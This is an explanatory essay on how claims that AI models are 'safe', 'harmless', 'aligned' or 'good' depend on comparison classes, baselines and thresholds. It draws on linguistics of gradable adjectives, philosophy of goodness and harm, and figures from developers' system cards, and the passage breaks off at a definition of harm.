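# Comparison classes in claims about AI safety, alignment and quality

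## What does it mean to judge an AI system against a comparison class?

A comparison class is the set of things against which a speaker judges something when calling it tall, good or safe. Someone who calls a dog big may mean big for a Great Dane or just big for a dog, and listeners often have to infer which. *Informational goals, sentence structure, and comparison class inference*, by Tessler, Tsvilodub and colleagues, reports three experiments on how listeners do this. People who build, test and regulate AI models make similar judgements when they call a model safe, harmless, good or aligned (roughly, disposed to act as its developers and users intend), usually after sending it a set of requests and grading the replies. On December 1, 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis launched a public safety index, which its *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes as a measure of how well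 models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Whether such judgements hold only relative to something else, such as an earlier model, a rival, a human being or a world without the system, depends partly on what the words mean and partly on how the tests work.

Suppose a developer tests a new model on 1,000 prompts and gets harmful replies to 2% of them. On the same prompts, its previous model gave harmful replies to 5% and a rival company's model to 1%. Before any testing, the developer had written down a limit of 0.1%. The new model is safer than its predecessor, with 60% fewer harmful replies, but less safe than the rival's model, with twice as many. Its rate is also twenty times the limit. All three comparisons use the same 2% result. If the developer announces that the new model "is safe", readers can't tell from that sentence alone which comparison it means. A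 customer who uses the old model may take the announcement as a reason to upgrade, while a regulator who knows about the limit will consider it false.

In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), a public report on its tests of the model, OpenAI forecast that its new GPT-5.6 Sol would produce sexual content forbidden by the company's policies in 0.07% of conversation turns. The figure for the older GPT-5.5 was 0.05%, so this was a rise of 40%. OpenAI nevertheless judged the rate low and wrote that the model "meets our safety bar in this area". This is nearly the reverse of the invented case, in which the model is better than its predecessor but still unacceptable.

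A comparator is the particular system, person or process with which an evaluation compares the system under test. In the invented case, the predecessor and the rival are both comparators. A comparison class can be much wider, and its width matters. "Safest of our models" compares the new model with one company's catalogue, while "safest in the world" compares it with everybody's. In its launch announcement for *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI makes both kinds of claim about alignment, calling the model the world's most aligned and also "our most aligned model".

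A baseline is the situation from which one measures a change in risk or performance. Suppose the test rates carry over to real use and users send a million prompts a month. If the old model would otherwise have stayed in service, replacing it cuts harmful replies from 50,000 a month to 20,000. If those users would otherwise have gone to the rival, the release raises harmful replies from 10,000 to 20,000. If they would otherwise have used no AI at all, it adds all 20,000. A developer who says a model adds little "marginal risk" is relying on one of these baselines, whether or not they say which.

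A fixed limit is a threshold of acceptable risk or performance that someone sets in advance, without reference to how other systems perform. The 0.1% in the example is a fixed limit only if the developer chose it that way, for example by asking how much harm users could bear. If the developer had chosen 0.1% because the best competitor achieved it, the threshold would be an implicit comparison with that competitor.

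Finally, a class-free claim is an evaluative claim made without naming a comparison class, whether or not it depends on one. The plainest example is "The new model is safe". In the first sentence of its June 2026 launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model "that we've made safe for general use". It later made both a class-free claim, that misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5 was low, and a claim that named a comparison, that this behaviour was similar to that of the earlier Claude Opus 4.8.

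### Four things that "relative" can mean

Calling safety relative means very little until we specify what it is relative to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relativism* illustrates this with two examples. Temperature measurements are relative to a scale, which is uncontroversial, but the idea that justice is relative to local norms has troubled philosophers since antiquity. Claims that AI safety is relative also include both uncontroversial and contentious ones.

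In the simplest case, the judgment is relative to other systems. A 2% failure rate is good next to 5% and poor next to 1%, and once someone names the comparator, everyone who accepts the counts has to accept the verdict. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that, in an automated behavioural audit, Mythos 5.1 scored slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 on misaligned behaviour overall, but better than Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

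A rate also depends on the situations it covers. Suppose that 900 of the developer's 1,000 prompts are everyday questions and 100 are attempts to trick the model. If all 20 of the new model's harmful replies were to tricks, it fails 20% of the time under attack and never in everyday use. If all 10 of the rival's were to everyday questions, the rival is safer against attackers but more dangerous for ordinary users, even though its overall rate is lower. The set of inputs, tasks or conditions behind a rate is its reference class of situations, which should not be confused with the class of systems being compared. The difficulty is an old one in probability theory. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek describes how the probability of an event can change with how it is classified, and argues that every leading interpretation of probability faces some version of the problem.

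A system's measured error rate depends on the situations chosen for the test. OpenAI built one of its main test sets for GPT-5.6 around conversations that its existing models were handling badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. To estimate behaviour in ordinary use, it took past ChatGPT conversations, had the new model rewrite the last reply and graded the results automatically. From this it expected about 8.6 violations of its harassment policy in every 100,000 turns. The choice of situations can also favour one system over another, because a test built from a predecessor's failures will tend to make the successor look better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fixed set of attacks that other AI models had devised to defeat earlier GPT models. Those earlier models did worse on it than the later model, as OpenAI says one should expect.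 Even a fair test can give mixed results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that in longer conversations the model did better than Opus 5 on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations.

A verdict can also be relative to a threshold. The new model fails a limit of 0.1% but would pass one of 3%, so the verdict depends on the threshold. It doesn't depend on other systems, since the model would fail the 0.1% limit even if every rival were ten times worse or no other model existed. The case for safety claims that need no comparison rests largely on this kind of relativity. But someone must choose the threshold and defend it, because the word "safe" does not specify one.

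The result of a comparison depends on who chooses the standard and whose aims or values it reflects. Suppose that 12 of the new model's 20 harmful replies were gory stories that adults had asked for, and that none of the rival's 10 were. A reviewer who sees no harm in such stories will count 8 harmful replies from the new model, or 0.8%, and rank it above the rival. OpenAI graded GPT-5.6 by whether its output broke OpenAI's own policies, with gore as one of the categories, but in *GPT-5.6* the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, has no objection to gore "if the user wants it" and treats a failure there mainly as a warning sign about control. The standard can also depend on who receives the reply. OpenAI sets stricter thresholds for users under 18 than for adults in areas such as sexual content and eating disorders, so a reply that is acceptable for a parent may be unacceptable for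 their child.

The dependence is easier to see with "aligned", because a model has to be aligned with something. Anthropic trains its Claude models towards the values in a document it calls Claude's constitution. A reader who rejects parts of that document could accept every measurement and still deny that the model is well aligned.

Only this last sense is close to what philosophers usually call relativism. On one account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, relativists hold that "is good" seems to describe a thing on its own, as "is made of steel" does, but is really short for "is good according to" some code or culture. Someone who rejects that view can still think that "safe" means "safer than the usual alternative", and someone who accepts it can think that safety is a matter of fixed limits, with each culture setting its own. An argument for one kind of relativity therefore doesn't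 support another, although the shared word makes them easy to confuse.

### What a claim means and what its evidence needs

The main question about comparison classes is whether a safety claim requires a comparison, and the answer can differ for the claim's meaning and its evidence. If the meaning requires one, the claim is incomplete until someone says what the system is being compared with. If the evidence requires one, nobody could have good grounds for the claim without testing something else as well.

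Erlewine (2017), in *Degree semantics*, notes that the standard for "tall" differs between basketball players and three-year-olds, while the standard for "180 cm tall" does not. "Harmful replies to 2% of these prompts" resembles "180 cm tall". Whether "safe" resembles "tall" is a question for theories of adjectives. Either way, how to find out a person's height or a model's failure rate is a separate question.

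The claim that a model gives harmful replies to fewer than 0.1% of prompts of a certain kind concerns one model, and it can be tested on that model alone. If the true rate were 0.1%, the chance of seeing no harmful reply in *n* randomly drawn prompts would be 0.999 to the power *n*, which drops below 5% at about 3,000 prompts. So 3,000 replies with none harmful would support the claim at the conventional 95% level of confidence. (The 1,000 prompts in the invented case were enough to show that the new model fails the limit, but too few to show that a model meets it, since a model right at the limit would give no harmful replies about 37% of the time.) *Towards Safe World Models*, a 2026 survey of models that predict how an environment will respond to actions, recommends claims this specific over a single safety score for a whole model. One of its examples is that a model's forecasts of where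 pedestrians will be are calibrated over three seconds on urban routes kept out of its training. That claim specifies a property, a span of time and a set of situations, but no other model.

All of this assumes that someone can recognise a harmful reply on sight. Often the grader is an AI model, and the evidence that its grades are right may then rest on a comparison. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) considered a Norwegian public agency that must choose a model when no test with agreed correct answers exists in its language and field. In their method, one AI model plays the user and probes the candidate, and another grades the conversation for severity. With no answer key, they checked whether the method could detect a known difference, between ordinary models and copies whose habit of refusing had been removed. With reliable graders and probers, a randomly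 chosen run of the ordinary model outscored a randomly chosen run of the altered copy between 89% and 100% of the time.

The reliable graders largely agreed on which model was safer and on which failures were critical, but often disagreed about the exact level of a score. A grader that is too strict marks both models too harshly, so subtracting one score from the other removes much of the error. Differences between the probing models did not cancel out in this way. Gautam and colleagues therefore allow only comparative claims from their method, under a fixed set-up, and rule out "universal-safety claims". When they compared two real candidates, Borealis and Gemma 3, which model was safer depended on the type of scenario and the measure of risk.

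This does not show that "safe" means "safer than". A bathroom scale with a faulty zero can show which of two suitcases is heavier but not whether either is under the airline's limit, which still applies. Similarly, the agency may well want to know whether one model is safe enough for the public but have only a test that compares two models.

One way around the gap is to argue from the comparison to the claim. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, study safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. Each has a claim, evidence and an argument that connects them. Where no agreed correct answers exist, developers often infer safety from a finding that the system is no worse than the human or automated system already doing the job. The comparison is then part of the argument and evidence,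 and the claim itself need not mention a comparison class. But the inference also requires that the existing system was acceptably safe, and Lee and colleagues point out that in many cases nobody ever formally certified it. This premise is false in the invented example, where the new model is no worse than its predecessor but the predecessor was fifty times over the limit.

A claim can also be comparative in meaning without requiring a side-by-side test. Two laboratories working independently could establish that one model is "safer than the rival" by testing one model each, provided that they used the same prompts and graded in the same way. In practice, these conditions are hard to meet. OpenAI cautions that scores from its earlier system cards are generally not directly comparable with its latest ones, because policies, graders and datasets change, and it reports updated scores for its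 older models alongside those for the new ones.

People compare AI systems partly because a number is hard to interpret on its own. Mowshowitz describes seeing a score in a system card and thinking, "well, is that good?" Someone who learns only that a model gave harmful replies to 2% of prompts has the same question. It would help to know that its predecessor's rate was 5% or a rival's was 1%, but it would also help to know that the limit was 0.1%, which involves no other model. The order of models on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard is useful to a customer choosing among them, but a customer deciding whether to use any of them needs other information, because one model will be at the top even if all of them are unsafe.

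## Do the words "safe", "harmless", "aligned" and "good" contain a comparison?

Linguists usually use "tall" as their example of a word that needs a comparison class. If "safe" works the same way, "the model is safe" needs one too. If "safe" works more like "closed", the sentence may be complete without one, and its truth may not depend on what other models are like.

### Two theories of "tall"

Kennedy (2004), in *Towards a Grammar of Vagueness*, sets out one of the two main theories of gradable adjectives, which are adjectives that apply in degrees, such as "tall", "old" and "expensive". The adjective links each thing to a degree, a point on a scale of height, age or cost. The bare adjective also needs a cut-off on that scale, and the context supplies it. In simplified notation:

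"x is tall" is true in context *c* if and only if height(x) > s(*c*)

Here s(*c*) is the standard for tallness in that context. As a first attempt, Kennedy takes it to be the average of a comparison class. Suppose the average dog is 6 years old and the average pug is 8. At 7, Spartacus, a pug in one of Kennedy's examples, would be old for a dog but not for a pug, so "Spartacus is old" could be true in one conversation and false in another. The comparative "x is taller than y" doesn't depend on s(*c*). It is true if and only if height(x) > height(y). "Safer than its predecessor" can therefore be quite definite even if "safe" is not.

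An average is only one way to set the standard. Kennedy mentions Delia Graff's proposal that a thing must exceed the norm by an amount that is significant given people's interests. He then argues that comparison classes can't explain every shift in standards. So a word can depend on context without depending on a comparison class. Whether a painter calls a ladder safe may depend on the painter's weight and the height of the wall, but not on other ladders.

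In 1980 Ewan Klein proposed a theory without degrees. On Kennedy's summary, the adjective applies directly to a comparison class and divides its members, with the cut-off near the middle of their order. Gaio (2009), in *A Granular Account for Gradable Adjectives*, develops a theory of this type and defines the comparative from a class of two:

x is taller than y if and only if, in the class {x, y}, x counts as tall and y does not

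In the earlier invented example, a developer's new model gave harmful replies to 2% of prompts, against 5% for its predecessor and 1% for a rival. If "safe" worked as Klein describes, the new model would count as safe in a class with its predecessor and as unsafe in a class with the rival. Gaio borrows rules from the logician Johan van Benthem to keep these classifications consistent. Under one rule, if the new model is safe and its predecessor unsafe in one class, the predecessor can't be safe and the new model unsafe in any other class, although both may be safe or both unsafe.

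Gaio argues for doing without degrees partly because children learn to use "tall" by comparing people, before they know what a centimetre is. Nobody has a unit of overall safety either, so the approach has some appeal for "safe". But Gaio offers it only for words like "tall", and it fits other gradable adjectives badly. Sassoon and Toledo's *Absolute and Relative Adjectives and their Comparison Classes* describes an experiment in which Kristen Syrett and colleagues showed people two glasses that were neither tall nor full. People picked the taller glass when asked for "the tall one", but rejected the request for "the full one". Someone told to take "the safe one" of two cracked ladders may well object in the same way that neither is safe.

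### Adjectives with an end to their scale

Kennedy and Louise McNally explain the difference between "tall" and "full" by the shape of their scales. Height has no maximum, so context has to supply a standard for "tall", which makes it a relative adjective. Cleanness has a maximum, the point at which no dirt is left, and anything short of it is at least a little dirty. On this theory, when a scale has an end, speakers use that end as the standard and do not look to the context. "Clean", "dirty", "full" and "closed" are therefore endpoint adjectives, which linguists usually call absolute, and they need no comparison with other things.

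Linguists tell the two types apart by testing them in sentences. "Tall for a ten-year-old" is natural, but "clean for a kitchen knife" is odd. "Perfectly clean" and "slightly dirty" are natural, but "perfectly tall" and "slightly tall" are not. The comparatives also differ in what they imply. One person can be taller than another when both are tall or when neither is, but if one glass is emptier than another, the other is not empty.

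Any English speaker can apply these tests to the words developers use to describe AI models. The judgments in the table are based on what sounds natural, and some speakers will disagree with them.

| Word | "For a" phrase | "Completely" and "slightly" | If A is more so than B, can B still qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| safe | "safe for a motorcycle" works, but hints that the thing isn't safe | completely safe, slightly unsafe | yes |
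| harmless | "harmless for a snake" gives a similar hint | completely harmless, slightly harmful | hardly |
| aligned | "well aligned for a small model" works, "aligned for a small model" is odd | completely aligned, slightly misaligned | yes for models, no for wheels |
| good | "good for a small model" works | neither ("perfectly good" means good enough) | yes |

"Good" behaves as a relative adjective, at least when it describes how well something does a job. "Harmless" behaves most like "clean". "Safe" and "aligned" behave like "clean" when combined with "completely" and "slightly", but not in comparatives. For example, a buyer can say that both cars are safe but the blue one is safer, without sounding contradictory.

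The "for a" test needs some care with "safe". Kennedy points out that "old for a pug" presupposes that the animal is a pug, so it is odd to call a beagle old for a pug. "Safe for children" names the people at risk and doesn't presuppose that the model is a child. Anthropic's phrase "safe for general use" names a use, and neither phrase supplies a comparison class.

Gaio notes that "safe" and "dangerous" allow different inferences. If it is dangerous to drive in Paris, it is dangerous to drive fast in Paris. If it is safe to drive fast in Des Moines, it is safe to drive in Des Moines. Neither inference works in reverse. Both seem to rely on the fact that speed makes driving more dangerous. The same pattern doesn't hold for a model that fails only on everyday questions, as the invented rival might.

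### Safe in every respect

Height is a single dimension, but health has many, including cholesterol, blood pressure and infections. In Sassoon's analysis in *The type of adjectives*, whether someone is "healthy" depends on how many of these dimensions they meet the norm on. By default, people are healthy if they meet it on every relevant dimension, and sick if they fall short on at least one. Context can change how many dimensions are required, and for some adjectives, such as "clever", context always has to set the number.

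Sassoon lists "safe", "healthy" and "clean" as words that go naturally with "in every respect", and "dangerous", "sick" and "dirty" as words that go with "in some respect". Sassoon's test using "except" supports the same division. "Except" needs a stated or implied "all" to make an exception to, so "healthy except for cholesterol" makes sense. So does "safe except for its answers about biological weapons", but "dangerous except for its answers about poetry" is hard to interpret.

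If "safe" works like "healthy", an average can mislead. Suppose a developer tests a model in ten areas, with the same number of prompts in each, and sets a limit of 0.1% harmful replies for every area. The model's rate is 0.01% in nine areas and 0.5% in the tenth. Its average is 0.059%, which is under the limit, but the model isn't safe because it exceeds the limit in one area, just as a patient with one serious disease isn't healthy.

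"Safer" becomes ambiguous as well. Sassoon allows "healthier" to mean healthier in all or most respects, or healthy in more respects. If "safer" means safer in every respect, neither Claude Opus 5.5 nor Opus 5 is safer than the other, since the newer model did better in some areas and worse in others. If it means safe in more respects, the safer model is the one that meets more norms, even if it is far worse in the area that matters most.

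Even when a word has several dimensions, the norm on each one may or may not come from a comparison class. A doctor could base a normal cholesterol level on the average of the population, which serves as a comparison class, or on the level at which heart disease becomes likely, which doesn't require one.

Moral adjectives are a useful parallel because they too have many dimensions and disputed standards. Faroldi and Soria Ruiz (2017), in *The Scale Structure of Moral Adjectives*, applied linguists' tests to "ethical", "virtuous", "generous", "cruel" and "despicable", with mixed results. An act can be ethical even if it could have been more ethical, and animal testing for science can be more ethical than animal testing for cosmetics without being ethical. Moral adjectives resemble "tall" in these respects. But "perfectly ethical" and "slightly unethical" both sound fine, as do "perfectly clean"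 and "slightly dirty", and naming a comparison class doesn't move the threshold. Calling a hotel "elegant for a Best Western", an example they take from work on aesthetic adjectives, suggests that it isn't elegant. They find the same effect with moral adjectives.

They explain "perfectly ethical" as "ethical in every respect", which doesn't require the scale to have an endpoint. "Completely safe" could likewise mean that the model is within its limit in every area, even if none of those limits is zero. So the test with "completely" is weak evidence that "safe" is an endpoint adjective.

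Faroldi and Soria Ruiz conclude that moral adjectives are relative, with a threshold somewhere along the scale, but that a comparison class doesn't move it. Whether an act is despicable, they suggest, depends on the moral values of the person judging it and not on what other acts one might compare it with. Their evidence is their own ear for a few dozen sentences, and they ask for more tests. Still, a threshold that is neither an end of the scale nor a product of comparison is just what a fixed limit of 0.1% would be, and "safe" could work like that. So could "aligned", once someone has said to whom or to what the model is supposed to be aligned. "Good" may divide, with its moral sense on this side and its job-performance sense closer to "tall". (The philosopher Peter Geach held that "good" always needs a noun to complete it, but a noun is not yet a comparison class.)

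### Comparing a thing with itself

Sassoon and Toledo think that every gradable adjective has a comparison class, even "clean" and "full". "Tall" compares a child with other children, while "full" compares a cup with its "counterparts", their term for the same cup at other times or in other possible circumstances, with more or less in it. The cup is full if it is at least as full as every counterpart, and a shirt is dirty if it is dirtier than at least one of its counterparts.

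Their reason is that the standards of endpoint adjectives shift more than a fixed endpoint would allow. People expect a clean surgical instrument to be cleaner than a clean kitchen knife, and they call a wine glass full at about half its capacity but not a teacup at two thirds. Carmen Rotstein and Yoad Winter let context put the threshold anywhere, but that makes it hard to explain why people refuse to call the fuller of two part-filled glasses "the full one". Counterparts explain both facts. A scalpel is normally sterile, so its class includes a very clean scalpel, and each part-filled glass is compared with a fuller version of itself. The theory also explains why "full for this restaurant" is acceptable when "full for a wine glass" is not, since "for this restaurant" picks out other evenings at the same restaurant.

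The theory gives an odd result for "safe". The other states a model could be in include its state before safety training, with its filters off, or under attack. If "safe" meant "at least as safe as in any of its normal states", a motorcycle in perfect repair with a careful rider would be safe, which many people would deny. The new model with 2% harmful replies would also be safe if its developer could not do better.

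Sassoon and Toledo can answer this, because they allow counterparts to represent how a thing should be as well as how it can be. If the class includes the new model as it should be, with harmful replies to no more than 0.1% of prompts, then the actual model is not safe. But this result depends entirely on the 0.1% figure, which has to come from outside the theory.

If Sassoon and Toledo are right even so, the comparison class for "safe" might contain only the model under discussion. They say other things affect the class only indirectly, by making certain counterparts easier to think of. A row of unusually full cups, for example, might make it easier to imagine the cup in front of you being fuller. Similarly, a rival that gets down to 1% could lead people who had accepted 2% from the new model to imagine that model doing better. This would explain why standards of safety tend to rise with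 the state of the art, without making rivals part of what "safe" means.

### Is everyday "safe" loose talk?

The philosopher Peter Unger argued in 1975 that "flat" means perfectly flat, so people who call a road flat are nearly always saying something false, though useful. One could similarly say that "safe" means free of all danger, and that people are speaking loosely when they call something safe despite small dangers. "Safe" would then need no comparison class, but hardly anything would be safe. A model that gives harmful replies at a rate of 0.1% would not be, since it produces 1,000 of them in every million replies. Testing a sample of prompts could not show that a model is safe in this strict sense, because a run of harmless replies can support a low rate but not a rate of zero.

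David Lewis gave a less strict version, in which a flat thing has no bumps except those that the speakers are ignoring, so everyday claims can be true. Lewis also observed that people in a conversation can become more precise more easily than they can become less precise again. Sassoon and Toledo use this to explain why "Both towels are clean, but the red one is cleaner" sounds natural, while "The red towel is cleaner than the blue one, but both are clean" sounds odd. In the second sentence, the speaker has just drawn attention to the dirt on the blue towel and can't go back to ignoring it.

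"Safe" doesn't seem to show the same effect, as it should if it meant "free of danger, apart from what we are ignoring". A regulator could say "The new car is safer than the old one, but both are safe" without taking anything back. People also say that a vaccine is safe but carries a tiny risk of an allergic reaction, whereas "The gas tank is empty, but there are still a few drops left" sounds like a contradiction. This suggests that the ordinary threshold for "safe" allows some danger, and that someone who calls the vaccine safe is speaking quite strictly. Lewis's account may well be right for "harmless", since "The model is harmless, but it sometimes does harm" sounds contradictory.

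A defender of the strict meaning could reply that everyone knows no product is free of risk, so people keep their tolerance even after someone mentions a difference. But then the tolerance, rather than the strict meaning, determines which products people call safe. Like any other threshold, the tolerance may or may not come from a comparison.

### How listeners fill in a missing class

When a speaker relies on a comparison class without naming it, the audience has to guess it. Tessler and Goodman (2022) studied these guesses in *Warm (for Winter)*. They recruited 837 people online and kept 750 after checks on attention and understanding. Each participant read 36 short scenes. In one, John sees a basketball player, Mary says "They're tall", and the participant completes the sentence "They're tall relative to other ___". The scenes covered 270 categories, each with a pair of opposite adjectives.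 About 60% of the 26,317 usable answers named the narrow category from the scene, such as basketball players. Most of the others named a wider one, such as people.

What people wrote depended on whether the adjective fitted their expectations. They were more likely to name the wide class for a tall basketball player and the narrow class for a short one. With jockeys it was the other way round, and with soccer players, whose height is nothing special, the adjective made no difference. Tessler and Goodman explain the pattern with a model in which the listener works out the height *x* and the class *c* together:

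L(x, c | u, k) ∝ S(u | x, c) × P(x | k) × P(c | k)

Here *u* is what the speaker said and *k* is what the listener knows about the person, for instance that she plays basketball. S is the chance that a speaker would choose to say *u* of someone of that height, given that class. The other two terms are the chance that a basketball player has that height and the chance that a speaker would have that class in mind. Most basketball players are tall for a person and few are tall for a basketball player, so "tall" probably means tall for a person. A simpler model, in which the listener doesn't consider the speaker's choice of words, predicts the opposite pattern.

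The model used knowledge about heights, temperatures and so on, but explained only 14% of the variation between items when it treated all classes as equally likely. It explained 77% when it gave more weight to everyday categories such as "dog" and to common words. So listeners seem to rely heavily on the category they would normally use for the thing.

The comparison people infer also depends on the wording and the surroundings. In the first of their three experiments, Tessler and colleagues showed people a normal-sized Great Dane alongside dogs of other breeds. People thought "That Great Dane is big" described it better than "That's a big Great Dane", which suggests that the dog is big for its breed. In the second, people filled in the noun themselves, and were more likely to write "dog" in "That's a big ___" than in "That ___ is big". In the third, 200 people heard about a distant dog and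 said what it was big relative to. People were more likely to take the same sentence to mean "big for a dog" when the other dogs in the picture were of mixed breeds than when they were all Great Danes. The position of the noun had a smaller effect, and among mixed breeds most people took even "a big Great Dane" to mean big for a dog.

None of these experiments used "safe" or any other word of praise or blame. The adjectives described qualities such as size, price and temperature, and people had to fill in the blank after "relative to other", so they named a class even if they hadn't been thinking of one. But if "safe" has a use that depends on a class, readers should make similar guesses about it. An announcement that prints a model's score beside its rivals' scores would encourage readers to take the rivals as the class, much as a picture full of Great Danes encourages people to compare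 a dog with other Great Danes. Expectations should matter too. A reader who thinks chatbots are riskier than other software would tend to take "it's safe" to mean safe for a chatbot, while one who thinks of them as harmless gadgets would be more likely to take it to mean safe for software in general. The reader who worries more about AI would then take the developer to be making the weaker claim.

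## Can anything be good or harmless without being compared with something else?

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the philosopher G. E. Moore argued that goodness was a simple property that could not be defined in terms of pleasure, survival or any other natural fact. He proposed testing whether something is good in itself by imagining that it exists entirely alone and asking whether its existence would still be good. Anything that passes is good even when there is nothing else to compare it with, so if Moore was right, at least some claims that a thing is good need no comparison class.

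### Good as a kind of thing

In *Good and Evil* (1956), Geach argued against Moore that nothing is just good or bad, and that "there is only being a good or bad so-and-so". He distinguished two types of adjective. "This is a red book" splits into two claims, that this is a book and that it is red. "This is a big flea" doesn't split into "this is a flea" and "this is big". If it did, a big flea would also be a big animal, since a flea is an animal. Geach called words like "red" predicative and words like "big" attributive, and held that "good" and "bad" are always attributive.

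Geach imagines two people looking at a distant object. One can see that it is red but not what it is. The other is colour-blind but has sharper sight, and can see that it is a car. Together they know that it is a red car. Nobody could learn that something is a good car by combining one report that it is good with another that it is a car. If someone says only "Seggie is good", listeners have to supply a noun, such as "man" or "deer-stalker", to know what the speaker means. Some nouns, such as "event", are too empty to help. Caesar's murder was a bad thing to happen to a living organism and a good fate for a man who wanted people to worship him, but Geach thinks it senseless to ask whether it was a good event.

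Geach argues that "good" keeps the same meaning from noun to noun, even though the features that make a knife good don't make a stomach good. He compares it to "the square of", which isn't ambiguous even though you can't square every number by multiplying it by the same number. Each number also has only one square, and similarly, what makes a knife good follows from what a knife is, regardless of anyone's tastes.

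R. M. Hare, one of the Oxford philosophers Geach was attacking, thought that people use "good" mainly to commend things. Geach pointed out that one can call somebody a good burglar without commending them. But he accepted that people who want a knife will normally choose one they think is good, and Hare used this point against him in a 1957 reply. According to Pigden's summary in *Geach on 'Good'*, Hare argued that a word can guide choices only if it is partly prescriptive, so "good" can't be purely descriptive. By Geach's account, the Oxford philosophers already agreed that "good" ordinarily needs a noun. They disagreed with him about whether the noun alone supplies the standard or the speaker also has to endorse one.

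Judith Jarvis Thomson developed Geach's side of the argument. *Thomson on goodness* (Lenman, 2018) describes her view that nothing is good full stop, only good in some way, such as good at football or at baking. In *Normativity* (2008), Thomson adds that only some kinds set a standard for their members. Being a toaster determines what a good toaster has to do, but being a pebble sets no such standard. A pebble can still be good for a particular use, such as skimming across a pond. Many AI models have no single job, so "a good model" is nearly as unspecific as "a good pebble", while "a good translator of Norwegian contracts" is much more specific.

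Moore still has defenders. Pigden is one of them, despite believing that nothing in the world has the property Moore described. Pigden argues only that "good" makes sense without a noun. A nuclear missile that would hit its target every time is a good missile, yet many people think it bad, and they don't mean that it is a bad missile or a bad weapon. Geach might say that they mean a bad artefact. But "artefact" is either too empty to set a standard, like "event", or implies a standard of efficiency, by which the missile is good. In *Simply Good*, Tucker concedes to Thomson that a wholly generic goodness is incoherent but denies that Moore's book depends on it.

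The missile is not a me­re oddity, since a very persuasive scam email is also excellent of its kind and still bad. So Geach probably went too far in saying "always". To explain why one word has both uses, Pigden offers a pair of definitions, roughly as follows:

x is a good K if and only if x meets the requirements for Ks to a high or satisfactory degree

x is good if and only if x meets the requirements for things in general to a high or satisfactory degree

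The requirements may come from the meaning of the noun, from convention, from someone's purposes or from morality. They may also be mistaken. Cecil Rhodes thought Captain Jamieson was a good man because of his ruthless zeal in extending the British Empire, and anyone who rejects that requirement will reject the verdict too. Neither definition mentions other things of the same kind.

### Good of its kind, or better than the rest

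People easily confuse being good of a kind with being better than most of that kind. In Pigden's example, a good fly-spray has to kill flies without hurting people. If every fly-spray on sale poisoned its users, none would be good, although one would presumably be the least bad. If manufacturers then replaced them all with safe, effective sprays, every one would be good. Neither would be possible if "good fly-spray" meant "better than the average fly-spray", because things can't all be below their own average, or all above it.

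The three models in the earlier invented example are like the poisonous sprays. All three exceed the limit, and ranking them doesn't bring any of them closer to meeting it.

Someone who thinks that "good" always involves a comparison class could widen the class to include fly-sprays that chemists might one day make. All the sprays on sale could then be worse than the average possible spray. But there are endless possible sprays, both useless and brilliant, so the average depends on which ones we count. Choosing them seems to require already having an idea of what a fly-spray should do.

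For some kinds of thing, being good does depend on comparison. Chess players try to beat other chess players, so how well someone must play to be good depends on how well the others play. Pigden's phrase "high or satisfactory" also allows comparison, since people often judge what is high by what others manage. This may be why "good" resembles "tall" in the linguists' tests when it describes how well something does a job. "Good for a small model" is like "good for a beginner", and a pianist can be good for a beginner without being a good pianist.

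### Is "good" short for "better than"?

Even if a good fly-spray need not be better than other fly-sprays, goodness might still involve another kind of comparison. Broome (1993), in *Goodness is reducible to betterness*, argues that anything we can say with "good" we can also say with "better than", so someone who knew which of any two alternatives was better would know everything about goodness.

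Broome doesn't think every adjective can be reduced to a comparison. "The Mississippi is wide" means that it is wider than a typical river, but "An electron has no width" means more than that nothing is narrower than an electron. Width has a zero, and ranking things by width doesn't show whether any of them is at zero. The question is whether goodness also has a zero, with good things above it and bad things below.

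Broome finds several uses of "good" that seem to involve no comparison, and argues that each comes from one. "It is a good thing you remembered the corkscrew" means that it would have been worse if you had forgotten it. To call someone's life good may mean that it is better for them to go on living than to die now, or that it is better that they live than that they never lived. A ranking of lives from worst to best isn't enough for the second meaning, which compares a world that contains the life with a world that doesn't.

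None of these comparisons involves a rival. Remembering the corkscrew is compared with forgetting it, however good other people's memories are. Broome reads "X is good" as "X is better than the standard", and the standard can be anything the context makes obvious. So Broome could treat a fixed limit as a comparison with an imaginary system. Saying that a model beats the 0.1% limit would mean that it does better than a model exactly at the limit. This makes the claim comparative in a sense, but nobody would have to find or test a second model.

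Broome thinks philosophers have wasted effort looking for more than this. Thomas Nagel asked whether it is terrible to die at 82. Broome replies that dying at 82 is worse than dying at 84 and better than dying at 81, and that there is almost nothing more to say. This works well for death, where nobody has to act on the answer, but less well for an inspector who must approve or ban a fly-spray and learns only that it is better than one brand and worse than another. Broome could answer that the inspector needs a different comparison, between having the spray on sale and not having it.

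The main objection comes from Derek Parfit's work on population. Suppose a couple have a child whose life goes well. Being born can't have been *better* for the child than never existing, because if the child had never existed, there would have been no one for that to be worse for. Parfit accepted this but held that being brought into existence may still be *good* for the child. If so, something can be good for someone without being better for them than the alternative.

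Broome suspects that by a good life Parfit means one that is better than an empty life, which contains no pleasure, no pain and nothing else good or bad. Pleasure and pain have natural zeros, so an empty life would give goodness a zero too. Broome objects with the example of a person who is unconscious from birth to death. One can sensibly ask whether it would have been better if that person had never lived, and some people would say yes. So the meaning of "good" isn't enough to make an empty life neutral. Broome concludes that wellbeing has a natural zero but goodness doesn't.

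Parfit was asking what is good for the child, but this reply is about whether it is better that the child's life takes place at all, which Broome holds is the question ethics is concerned with. A reader who thinks Parfit's question matters as well needn't be persuaded. Broome's concession about wellbeing also matters for "harmless". If pain has a natural zero, "this caused no pain" is like "an electron has no width", and so is "the model gave no harmful replies". People can understand such claims without a ranking because the claims are about a zero.

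### Harm and what would otherwise have happened

Harm seems more obviously comparative than goodness, because harming people usually involves making them worse off. The most widely held view is the counterfactual comparative account:

An event harms a person if and only if that person would have been better off had the event not happened

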